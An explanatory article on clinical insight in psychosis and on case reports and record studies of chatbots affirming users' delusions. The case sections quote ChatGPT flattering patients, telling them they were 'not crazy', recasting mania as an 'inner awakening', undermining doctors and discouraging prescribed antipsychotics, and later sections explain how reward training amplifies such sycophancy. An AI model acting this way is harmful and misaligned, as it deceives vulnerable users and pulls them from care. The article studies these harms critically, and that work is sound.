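# Clinical insight in psychosis and chatbots that affirm delusional beliefs

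## What do psychiatrists mean by insight, and how do they measure it?

Clinical insight is a patient's awareness that they are ill, that certain experiences are symptoms, and that they need treatment. Clinicians assess it mostly in psychosis, a loss of contact with reality marked mainly by delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. A delusion is a belief that a person holds despite contrary evidence and that their culture does not share. Psychosis is typical of schizophrenia, but it also occurs in severe depression and in mania, a period of abnormally high or irritable mood in which a person has great energy, sleeps little and often makes reckless decisions.

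In *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia and their relationship with neurocognition*, a review of the research, Chen and Gao (2026) estimate that about 50 to 80% of people with schizophrenia have poor insight. *Dimensions of Hallucinations and Delusions in Affective and Nonaffective Illnesses* reports nearly 60% for schizophrenia and nearly 50% for manic depression with psychosis. The figure depends heavily on when and how the doctor asks. In *Insight and psychosis*, Anthony David (1990) cited a World Health Organization study of recent cases in which 97% lacked insight, and an older survey of 68 long-term patients in which only about a third denied any mental illness.

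### Three dimensions

Early doctors considered lack of insight the hallmark of psychosis, according to *Instruments for assessing insight in psychosis*, a systematic review of the scales by Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues (2025). In 1934 the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis provisionally defined insight as "a correct attitude to morbid change in oneself", but warned that nearly every word of the definition needed discussion. The German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers had already set a stricter standard, which required patients to judge correctly both what kind of illness they had and how severe it was. He believed no psychotic patient could do so for long.

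David thought this too strict, because it requires people whose minds are by definition not working properly to have more self-knowledge than most healthy people do. He proposed that insight comes in degrees and has three overlapping dimensions: awareness of having a mental illness, the ability to relabel delusions and hallucinations as pathological, and compliance with treatment. Many later researchers, including Chen and Gao, refer to recognising a need for treatment instead of compliance.

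A patient can have one dimension of insight without the others. Owen, an invented patient, hears his neighbours' voices through the wall and believes they are poisoning his water. In one version of his story, he takes his tablets every morning because the nurse brings them, but says he is perfectly well and the poisoning is real. He accepts treatment but has neither of the other dimensions. In a second version, he says the poison has made him ill, so he does not need a psychiatrist. He has only some awareness of illness. In a third, he says the voices cannot be real, but he attributes them to lack of sleep and sees nothing wrong with himself. He has only relabelling, and only part of it, because he does not count the voices as a symptom. David compared that attitude to a healthy person's view of a vivid nightmare.

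How firmly Owen believes in the poisoning is also a separate matter. In a pilot study of 18 day patients, David and a colleague found that patients' views on medication and on seeing a psychiatrist were strongly correlated with each other (r above 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match) but only weakly correlated with the strength of their delusional conviction (r below 0.5). Conviction can also change over time, and some recovering patients go through a phase of "double awareness" in which they alternate between believing and doubting the delusion. A patient can therefore become surer of a delusion while still taking his tablets, or begin to doubt it while still denying that he is ill.

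### The scales

David turned the scheme into a short interview of seven items, each scored from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 14. The interviewer notes whether the patient accepts treatment and whether he ever asks for it. The interviewer then asks whether he thinks he is ill, whether the illness is mental, and how he explains it. The last questions ask whether he thinks his belief might not be true, or the voice might not really be there, and how he explains that. If he answers "never", the interviewer skips the remaining questions on that dimension.

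The Owen who takes his tablets would score 2 points, for accepting treatment that he never requests. The Owen who believes he was poisoned would also score 2, for thinking himself ill, but would get no more points because he denies that the illness is mental. The Owen who sleeps badly would score 3: two points for saying that the voices are not there and one for blaming tiredness. These three very different patients get almost the same total. *Mapping Insight Dimensions and Symptom Dynamics in Schizophrenia* (Rae, Lavigne and colleagues, 2025) points to this problem with global scores, which hide the fact that the dimensions of insight vary independently.

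Most research now relies on one of four instruments. They differ in who does the rating, and even in which direction the numbers run.

| Scale | Who rates | What it covers | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule for the Assessment of Insight, Expanded (SAI-E) | Clinician, in an 11-item interview | The three dimensions, plus awareness of the illness's consequences and attribution of symptoms to it | Higher means better insight |
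| Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder (SUMD) | Clinician, in an interview | Awareness of the disorder, of the effects of medication and of social consequences; then awareness and explanation of each symptom, past and present | Higher means poorer insight |
| Birchwood Insight Scale | Patient, by answering eight statements | The three dimensions, with statements such as "I do not need medication" | 0 to 12; higher means better insight |
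| Item G12 of the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) | Clinician, with one rating | Overall "lack of judgment and insight" | 1 to 7; higher means poorer insight |

On the Birchwood scale, an answer that shows insight earns 2 points, "unsure" earns 1 and the opposite answer earns 0, and the three dimensions count equally toward the total (Cooke, Peters and colleagues, 2007, *Insight, distress and coping styles in schizophrenia*). On G12, researchers commonly treat a score of 4 or more as lack of insight.

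Hazan and colleagues reviewed fifteen insight scales and found most of them reliable. They also found that patients' own ratings often differ from their clinicians', and that developers have seldom tested whether a scale detects change in a patient over time. Without such tests, it is hard to use a scale to tell whether an event has worsened a person's insight.

Another limitation is that a healthy person and a patient with no insight will both answer with an emphatic no when asked whether they have a mental illness. Curk, Gurbai and Freyenhagen (2020), in *Removing Compliance*, conclude that insight scales make sense only once somebody has already decided the person is ill.

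### How a patient takes disbelief

David added a question that doesn't count toward the total of 14: "How do you feel when people don't believe you?" The interviewer matches the reply to one of five graded answers. "They're lying" scores 0, being still sure despite what others say scores 1, confusion scores 2, wondering whether something is wrong with oneself scores 3, and "that's when I know I'm sick" scores 4. In the pilot study, these scores agreed fairly well with three psychiatrists' joint judgement of each patient's insight (r = 0.68), though 18 patients are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. David valued the question because it shows how much other people's opinions influence a patient without openly confronting them, which can backfire.

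Psychologists call this type of question a test of "reaction to hypothetical contradiction". In *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions*, Waller, Freeman and colleagues (2011) used another form of it, asking 13 people with strongly held delusions to imagine a piece of evidence that clearly contradicted the belief. They classed a reply as flexible if the person would then drop the delusion or hold it with a different degree of conviction, and as inflexible if the person ignored the evidence or called it irrelevant. Both forms concern reality testing, which means checking a belief against evidence, as in Waller and colleagues' question, and against other people's judgement, as in David's. David's top two answers also go beyond doubt about the belief, because the patient draws a conclusion about his own health.

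### Cognitive insight

In the 2000s Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, and his colleagues described a separate ability called cognitive insight, the capacity to question one's own beliefs and accept correction, whether or not one thinks oneself ill. On the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, people rate their own agreement with 15 statements from 0 ("do not agree") to 3 ("agree completely"). *Cognitive insight in psychosis* explains the scoring. Nine statements measure self-reflectiveness (0 to 27), including one about being willing to reconsider when another person calls a belief mistaken. The other six measure self-certainty (0 to 18), for example "I know better than anyone else what my problems are". The composite score is self-reflectiveness minus self-certainty.

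Suppose Owen gives 1 point to six of the self-reflectiveness statements and 2 points to the other three, for a total of 12. On self-certainty he gives 3 points to three statements, 2 to one and 1 to each of the last two, for a total of 13. His composite is 12 − 13 = −1, on a range from −18 to 27. If his self-certainty drops to 8 a month later and his self-reflectiveness stays at 12, the composite rises to 4. It would also rise to 4 if his self-reflectiveness increased by five points and his self-certainty stayed the same, so the two scores are worth reporting separately.

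Clinical and cognitive insight are only modestly related. Chen and Gao describe a cohort of patients whose cognitive insight, measured by the Beck composite, fell over a year while their clinical insight, measured by the SUMD, improved. People may come to accept that they are ill without becoming more willing to question what they think. A practical advantage of the Beck scale is that it also works for people with no diagnosis.

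### Why patients may not see that they are ill

In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia for patients who did not know they were paralysed. David retells a later case in which an examiner placed a patient's paralysed left hand between his own two hands and asked whose hands these were. The patient replied blandly that all three were the examiner's.

Some clinicians and campaigners now use the word "anosognosia" for schizophrenia as well. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, describes unawareness of illness as typically a symptom of schizophrenia "rather than a coping strategy" and compares it with anosognosia after brain damage, in a passage reprinted by the Treatment Advocacy Center (2023), an American advocacy group. *Anosognosia in schizophrenia* applies the term directly to schizophrenia. The two conditions are similar in that both kinds of patient may accept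 hospital care while denying that anything is wrong, and neither seems to be pretending. David raised the possibility of an undetected lesion in the right half of the brain, though he called the idea highly speculative.

Later evidence weighs against the idea that a general failure of brain function causes poor insight. If it did, tests of memory, attention and planning should predict insight well, but they hardly do. The first of three meta-analyses that Chen and Gao review pooled 35 studies and found a correlation of about 0.17 between insight and neurocognition, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in insight between patients. The largest, with 123 studies and almost 15,000 people, found even weaker links. Brain imaging implicates several networks rather than a single region. Patients can also recognise mental illness in others when they don't recognise it in themselves. In one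 study that David cites, 20% of 113 men with schizophrenia who were about to leave hospital said that they had been mentally ill, but 46% said they would regard a person who heard voices as mentally ill.

None of this quite rules out the comparison. Anosognosia after brain damage can be confined to a single deficit, and standard tests might miss an equally narrow fault in schizophrenia. But nobody has found one, so for now the term "anosognosia" describes the unawareness in schizophrenia without explaining it.

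There are at least three other explanations. The oldest is denial, in which the patient is partly aware of being ill but pushes the knowledge away because the diagnosis is shameful and frightening. Cooke and colleagues tested this on 65 outpatients in London. Patients who were more aware of their symptoms and problems were more distressed, as the theory predicts, but those who relied on denial as a way of coping did not have less insight or less distress than the rest. The test is not decisive, because the researchers measured denial with a questionnaire and a person deep in denial may not report it.

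Chen and Gao favour metacognition, which they define as the ability to assemble scattered experiences into a coherent account of oneself and other people and to use that account in daily life. Researchers measure it by asking patients to tell their life stories and rating the transcripts. In a sample of 324 patients, those with good insight had higher ratings even after researchers adjusted for symptoms. This association may be partly circular, because Chen and Gao's example of good metacognition is a patient who describes his voices as symptoms that get worse under stress, and the same statement would earn points on any insight scale. They concede that no study has yet tested the whole pathway from neurocognition through metacognition to insight.

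The third explanation attributes poor insight to a disturbance in how the patient experiences having a self at all. According to *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia*, the typical schizophrenic delusion comes as a revelation, with the kind of certainty people have about being in pain, and the patient rarely looks for evidence to support it. Many patients also live in the psychotic world and the shared one at once, and both seem real to them. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler called this double bookkeeping. It would explain why Owen takes his tablets and follows the ward's routine but never stops believing in the poisoners.

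### What insight brings, and what it costs

Patients with poor insight tend to do worse. Vlachos, Selakovic and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Clinical Insight at First Month in Predicting Relapse*, followed 88 people in Athens for a year after a first episode of psychosis. By the G12 item, 16% had insight at the start, 69% after a month and 87% after a year. Patients who had insight at one month were less likely to be among the 22 who went back into hospital. But the study had enrolled 225 people, and those who dropped out may have had the least insight. Patients without insight at one month also had worse delusions then, and the analysis did not adjust for this, so poor insight may simply have been a sign that they had recovered less.

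Poor insight is only loosely linked to refusing treatment. David cites a study of 100 long-term patients, of whom 31 agreed that they had needed a hospital, a psychiatrist or a doctor. Fourteen of those 31 took their medication, compared with 12 of the other 69. Patients with insight were more likely to take their medication, but more than half of them still did not.

Researchers also describe an insight paradox, in which the awareness that makes treatment more likely tends to come with more depression and a poorer quality of life. Chen and Gao report that in meta-analyses the link with depression is small but reliable, and stronger in patients who have internalized the stigma of mental illness. The link with suicide is weak and inconsistent. Among 142 patients, Rae and colleagues found that depressive symptoms were directly connected to awareness of being ill, but not to relabelling. Thinking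 of oneself as mentally ill may be more painful than accepting that a voice is not real. However, the study measured patients only once, so it could not show which came first, and Vlachos and colleagues found no relation between insight and depression in Athens. Still, the risk is serious enough that therapies to improve insight need to address stigma as well.

### Does insight mean agreeing with the doctor?

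Some patients and scholars reject the concept of insight. Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Insight in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, summarise Slade and Sweeney's objection that "insight" amounts to agreeing with the doctor and that the label does an injustice to people who understand their own experience differently. Curk and colleagues make a more detailed case against the concept, based on the scales used to measure it. Most of these scales give patients points for accepting treatment, although a patient can have clear-sighted reasons to refuse it, such as side effects.

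The critics' best example is the top of the G12 item. As they read it, a patient who denies having any disorder or needing treatment rates 6, "severe", if he takes the treatment anyway and 7, "extreme", if he does not, so obeying a doctor he believes is wrong would show more insight than refusing. The wording in Lundbeck's *Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS)*, a drug company's copy of the scale, only partly supports this reading. The patient at level 6 is in denial "though compliant", but the patient at level 7 must interpret the treatment delusionally, for instance as punishment or persecution, and "may thus refuse to cooperate". Refusal alone is therefore not enough for a 7. The critics still have a point, because a patient who calmly denies being ill and declines the drugs for an ordinary reason fits neither level, and the clinician still has to choose a rating.

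The meaning of "insight" matters most in court. *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, a survey of English cases, found that "lacks insight" often meant that the person disputed having a mental illness. Curk and colleagues fear that judges take the phrase to mean that the person lacks self-knowledge in general, and decide questions of liberty on that basis.

Defenders of the concept answer that insight is self-knowledge, "a conversation we have with ourselves about what we truly believe", and that the concept isn't to blame for careless use in court. Curk and colleagues quote this reply and object that it starts by describing self-knowledge but ends up describing acceptance of a medical account. David's original paper offers a better defence. He described a young woman who attributed her illness on some days to her "ego boundaries" and on others to a chemical imbalance, repeating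 whatever her latest doctors had told her. He called this pseudo-insight and gave her no credit for it, so he evidently required more than agreement with doctors. His schedule also gives full marks to patients who attribute their illness to stress or family history, if their background makes that reasonable.

On balance, the objection is strong against treating compliance as a dimension of insight. It is much weaker against relabelling, because there is usually a fact about whether the neighbours are poisoning the water. *The assessment of insight across cultures* suggests loosening the standard much further, by crediting insight to anyone who acknowledges a change in body or mind that impairs social life and feels a need to be restored, whatever they blame for it and wherever they go for help. Many people who explain illness through religion or spirits would then not be judged to lack insight.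 But the proposal would also credit insight to the version of Owen who believes he has been poisoned and wants an antidote.

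## What have clinicians seen in patients whose chatbots affirmed their delusions?

In August 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial suggesting that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, gives his two reasons: the conversations seem very realistic, and few people understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoia. Østergaard had no patients to report, and the idea began as a gut feeling while he was trying out chatbots himself, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He has since become "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but he calls his opinion uninteresting until somebody tests it.

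By the summer of 2025, Keith Sakata, a research psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had written on social media that he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after "losing touch with reality because of AI". He called AI "the trigger" but "not the gun", and named sleep loss, drugs and mood episodes as other factors, as Dupré reports in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*. A count of admissions cannot establish whether chatbots had affirmed the patients' delusions or whether the patients knew they were ill.

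Other psychiatrists at UCSF use the term AI-associated psychosis for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, because the term does not imply a cause. One of them, Karthik Sarma, describes three possibilities in an article from UCSF (2026). Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It may bring on psychosis in a person who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may hasten or worsen an illness that would have developed anyway.

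In October 2025 Adrian Preda, the editor-in-chief of *Psychiatric News*, proposed a syndrome of "AI-induced psychosis". The features he lists in *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*, a podcast with computer-generated hosts whose script he checked, are delusions (often about the chatbot itself), unstable mood, severe loss of sleep and impaired insight. But most psychotic patients have impaired insight, so its presence in these patients does not show that a chatbot caused it. Preda also reports that patients regain insight relatively quickly once they stop using the chatbot. However, he relies on individual case reports without a comparison group, and patients in hospital usually also get sleep and medication, which could also improve insight. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) list limited insight as a possible feature in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, but they cite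 Preda and add no independent evidence.

### A man who asked ChatGPT what mania is

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript of the patient's chatbot conversation and the hospital's own assessment, which press accounts usually lack. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, more psilocybin in liquid form, about a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He talked at length with ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". After a week, his worried partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department in England.

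He told the doctors that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it because of a link with AI. His insight was limited. He accepted that something had changed, but the main change he recognized was that he couldn't sleep.

The transcript runs from the days after he took the drugs until he was in the emergency department awaiting detention. In some replies, ChatGPT sensibly advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But most of its replies encouraged him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it reinterpreted the idea as a change in perception, but also assured him that he was "not lost in delusion".

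ChatGPT's replies about his health bear more directly on insight. Probably after he reached the hospital, he asked what mania was. ChatGPT replied that mania "usually comes with a loss of insight", and added, "But you're here, checking in, wanting care." The reply implied that his question showed he still had insight, and that this was a reason to doubt he was manic. But asking about mania shows awareness of illness only if the patient thinks the answer might apply to him, and he may ask simply because a doctor has just used the word.

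He also asked why he was in hospital. ChatGPT replied that people who lacked the context of his "inner awakening" could mistake it for mania or psychosis. That reply gave the man an answer to David's question about being disbelieved and a reason to dismiss the doctors.

The doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He declined it, citing advice from the chatbot, and the transcript contains replies discouraging the drug. The doctors judged that he lacked the capacity to consent to admission because of his poor insight, and detained him under the Mental Health Act, which allows up to 28 days for assessment and initial treatment. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another patient, a 19-year-old whose chatbot encouraged him to skip doses.

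On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine. He also took a sleeping drug and had three sessions with a psychologist, and the staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal, his grandiose ideas receded and his insight improved. Back at home, he showed both awareness of illness and relabelling when he called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis" and recognised that the chatbot had amplified his ideas.

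The improvement had faded by the time he entered a private hospital soon afterwards for a voluntary six-week stay. The staff found that he had hypomania, a milder form of mania, and poor insight again. He refused olanzapine once more, but this time the staff judged that he had the capacity to refuse and stopped it. He recovered over the next few weeks with group therapy and no antipsychotic.

This second loss of insight is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because his care plan at home still restricted chatbot use, with his consent, and Shah and Morrin mention no return to heavy use. His insight was poor when his mood was high and better when it settled, as one would expect in mania with or without a chatbot. The first improvement is also hard to interpret, because he started olanzapine, slept, stayed off drugs and lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time. Shah and Morrin think drug use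 was the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative, although they conclude in their abstract that chatbots may "impair the development of insight".

The transcript clearly shows that ChatGPT affirmed his delusions. The evidence that it made him more convinced of them is weaker. It comes from his partner's impression and his own later account, in which he wrote that he had begun "ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors". There are no ratings of his insight on any scale, so any effect on it can only be inferred from the order of events. The best evidence of an effect is his first refusal of olanzapine, because he gave the chatbot as a reason. But he refused the drug again later, when he was supposed to have stopped using ChatGPT.

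### Two more first episodes

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old patient, a medical professional who had never been psychotic before. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder, and took a prescribed stimulant. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it, among other things, whether he had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it reassured her, "You're not crazy."

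Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions disappeared with an antipsychotic, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which had been updated to GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, after she had again been sleeping little, the delusion about her brother returned and she was readmitted for three days.

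Pierre and colleagues think the chat logs from the first episode show that ChatGPT helped the delusion to form. The second episode arose largely without its encouragement, which supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. Both explanations may be partly right, because a delusion that forms with a chatbot's help may later return without it. The case also suggests that technical knowledge offers limited protection, since the patient had worked with language models and knew well how they work. We learn less about her insight, because Pierre and colleagues report that her delusions resolved, but not whether she came to see them as symptoms.

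In both of these cases the patient had taken a drug that can contribute to psychosis. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who had taken no such drug and had no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually began discussing personal matters with it. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He entered hospital voluntarily, but the staff gave him sedatives against his will. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full time.

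Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. Their case is stronger than the others because it has fewer competing explanations, but it does not rule out Sarma's first possibility. A man who is becoming manic may well start typing to a chatbot for hours, and eight weeks is long enough for his illness to have begun unnoticed.

### How common is it?

Case reports can't be used to answer this question, because doctors write up the patients who surprise them. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining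 notes. This left 73 people, whom they sorted into three groups.

| What the notes described | Patients | In a first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions involving AI, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 patients in the top row are about one in 7,700 of the total. Bergson and colleagues classified the chatbot's role in each case using a scheme by the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues. The chatbot was an "amplifier" that made existing symptoms worse in 18 cases (64%), and the object of the delusion in six. It was a "catalyst", bringing on symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only three.

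The high share of first episodes may be the most informative result. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, explained in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people at the start of a psychosis find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers". If she is right, they turn to chatbots while they are deciding whether they are ill. But the study did not measure insight, and the comparison between groups may be skewed because patients with a long illness have many more notes in which a doctor might mention ordinary chatbot use, such as asking for a recipe.

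Of the 28 cases, 24 were recorded after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model is known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy. About 57% of the study period came after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. The excess is real, but it could have causes other than GPT-4o. More people were using chatbots by then, and after the press coverage of 2025, doctors had more reason to ask about them and record the answers. Doctors also named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, so some of the 24 patients may never have used GPT-4o. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish cause.

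Olsen and colleagues, a Danish team that included Østergaard, did a similar search, which Petrova (2026) describes in *AI and mental health*. They searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, treated between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found mentions in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes suggested possible harm, including 11 whose delusions had worsened. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to learn about their symptoms or for company.

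Both searches miss patients whose doctors did not ask about chatbot use and people who never saw a psychiatrist. Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that the records undercount chatbot use, but they could also overstate the harm, because a doctor who notes that delusions worsened during heavy use cannot know whether they would have worsened anyway.

OpenAI has published a much larger number, estimating in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". With 800 million weekly users, this is about 560,000 people, as Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Echo Chamber of One*. The estimate is based on the company's own automated analysis of conversations. It would include a person with long-standing schizophrenia who mentions hearing voices,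 and a manic person with no delusions. It does not measure how many people ChatGPT made ill or how many had their delusions affirmed by it. OpenAI's figure is hardly comparable with Bergson and colleagues' 0.013%, which is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years rather than of ordinary users in one week, although they say that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's.

In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, Torous, who specialises in psychosis, says he expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but none came. He thinks it is "very rare" for chatbots to be a catalyst for psychosis. His experience is consistent with the reports from San Francisco and Tennessee, because at the Vanderbilt rate, a clinic that treated 2,000 patients over the same period would expect about a quarter of a case. Torous also runs a digital psychiatry division, so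 he is less likely than most doctors to have missed cases by not asking about chatbots.

### What should it be called?

Preda believes the condition is new. He compares it to monomania, a nineteenth-century diagnosis for people consumed by a single idea, and contrasts this focus on one idea with the racing, scattered thoughts of mania. The published cases don't fit the contrast well. Shah and Morrin's patient and Pierre and colleagues' patient both had flight of ideas, the rapid jumping between topics that Preda considers typical of mania.

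Au Yeung and colleagues give better reasons for a separate diagnosis. People have long had delusions about technology, but earlier technology did not help them work out the details. A recognised name would also prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and help regulators count cases. But they also point out that doctors can already record chatbot use as a stressor within existing diagnoses, that "AI psychosis" implies an unproven cause, and that there are no figures on heavy users who come to no harm.

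Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, see a familiar illness with new content. Patients have built delusions around books, films, radio and television, and now they build them around chatbots. Carlbring and Andersson accept that a chatbot differs, but only in that it answers. Torous makes the same point from his clinical experience. He can persuade patients that the television is not talking to them, but a chatbot really is. They then have to accept that the conversation took place and still doubt what the chatbot told them, which is harder reality testing.

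A third group doubts that "psychosis" is the right word. James MacCabe of King's College London told *WIRED* that it is "a misnomer" and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better, as quoted in the mailing-list post *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*. Morrin and his colleagues reviewed reported cases and found clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thinking, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. However, most psychiatrists use "psychosis" for delusions alone, and MacCabe's term fits the hospital cases poorly because two of the three patients described above were manic, and Pierre and colleagues considered mania a possible diagnosis for the third. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) adds the case of a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. She heard the voices of ancestors and politicians and was later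 diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

These patients are best understood as having a familiar illness. Mania alone can cause grandiose ideas and poor insight, so a chatbot that affirms a manic patient's beliefs is adding to an illness that may already include both. It is less clear whether this is also true of people who became deluded but never reached a hospital, because nobody has examined them as closely.

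The name "AI psychosis" may also affect how patients understand themselves. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may come to interpret their experiences through a label they first met online or in conversation with a chatbot. A patient who says "I had AI psychosis" has recognised that he was ill and relabelled his delusion as a symptom. But if he takes the name to mean that the chatbot alone caused his illness, he may think that avoiding it is enough to stay well. The woman who looked for her brother fell ill again while using a less compliant chatbot, after restarting a stimulant, coming off her antipsychotic and losing sleep.

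## Can a chatbot's agreement weaken insight?

Chatbots agree too readily mainly because of how companies train them. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare its answers, and the developers build a "reward model" that predicts those ratings, then adjust the chatbot so its answers score well. But raters tend to like answers that confirm what they already believe, so the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy, as Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technological folie à deux*. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that answers that match a user's views are more likely to win such comparisons.

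Even a small bias in raters' choices can have a large effect on a chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then makes the chatbot agree much more than before. As an invented example, suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If nothing else distinguishes the answers, the standard method multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/β), where β sets how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. At β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree 98% of the time.

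Users' ratings can add to the problem. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company later withdrew the update as too sycophantic and said that its combined changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### How agreement might affect each part of insight

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, use the term "co-creation" for the way a user and a chatbot build a delusion together. Scientific American reports that in 17 reported cases Morrin's team examined, chatbots tended to build on users' beliefs with little or no disagreement. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which the user types a belief, the chatbot's reply takes it up and strengthens it, and the user types the stronger version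 into the same conversation. The loop describes how conviction could grow, and extending it to insight takes a further step that differs for each dimension of insight.

Relabelling is probably the part of insight most at risk, because a chatbot can offer the patient a more attractive label for his experiences before a doctor offers a diagnosis. Morrin and colleagues found that spiritual or messianic delusions were one of three common themes in press reports, along with godlike AI and romance, according to *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026). "Awakening" explains sleeplessness, racing thoughts and a sense of great significance about as well as "mania" does, and it is much more flattering. But if a patient already believes he is awakening when a chatbot agrees, he has no insight to lose. Few patients have insight at the start of a first episode, so a chatbot is more likely to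 delay their insight than to weaken it.

Awareness of illness is open to simple reassurance, such as the "You're not crazy" that ChatGPT gave the woman looking for her dead brother.

A chatbot that contradicts a doctor may weaken a patient's recognition that he needs treatment, as it did for the man in England who refused olanzapine. However, a patient can follow bad advice about a drug and still know that he is ill, so such a refusal is weak evidence of lost insight.

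A chatbot's agreement could affect both parts of cognitive insight. It could raise self-certainty directly. It could also reduce self-reflectiveness, because people usually reconsider a belief when somebody disagrees with it. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may prefer a companion who never rejects them, and so lose chances to test their beliefs on other people. Nielsen and Osler add that such a user may not feel cut off, because he shares his world with the chatbot even as it becomes more private. They call this "existential drift". If they are right, telling him to check his ideas with someone else may not help, because he thinks he has already done so.

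To test their loop, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. But no human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the result shows only that the loop is possible.

The title of Dohnány and colleagues' paper compares this loop to *folie à deux*, or shared delusional disorder, in which two people hold the same delusion and strengthen it in each other. DSM-5 no longer lists the disorder as a separate diagnosis. In the classic form, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to a healthy close companion, and the two often live cut off from other people. The isolation and mutual reinforcement fit the chatbot cases well. The roles fit less well, because the chatbot usually takes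 the companion's place, and Dohnány and colleagues make no strong claim that it believes anything. The comparison is therefore better at explaining how an existing delusion might harden than how a healthy person might acquire one.

### How a sound reasoner can go wrong

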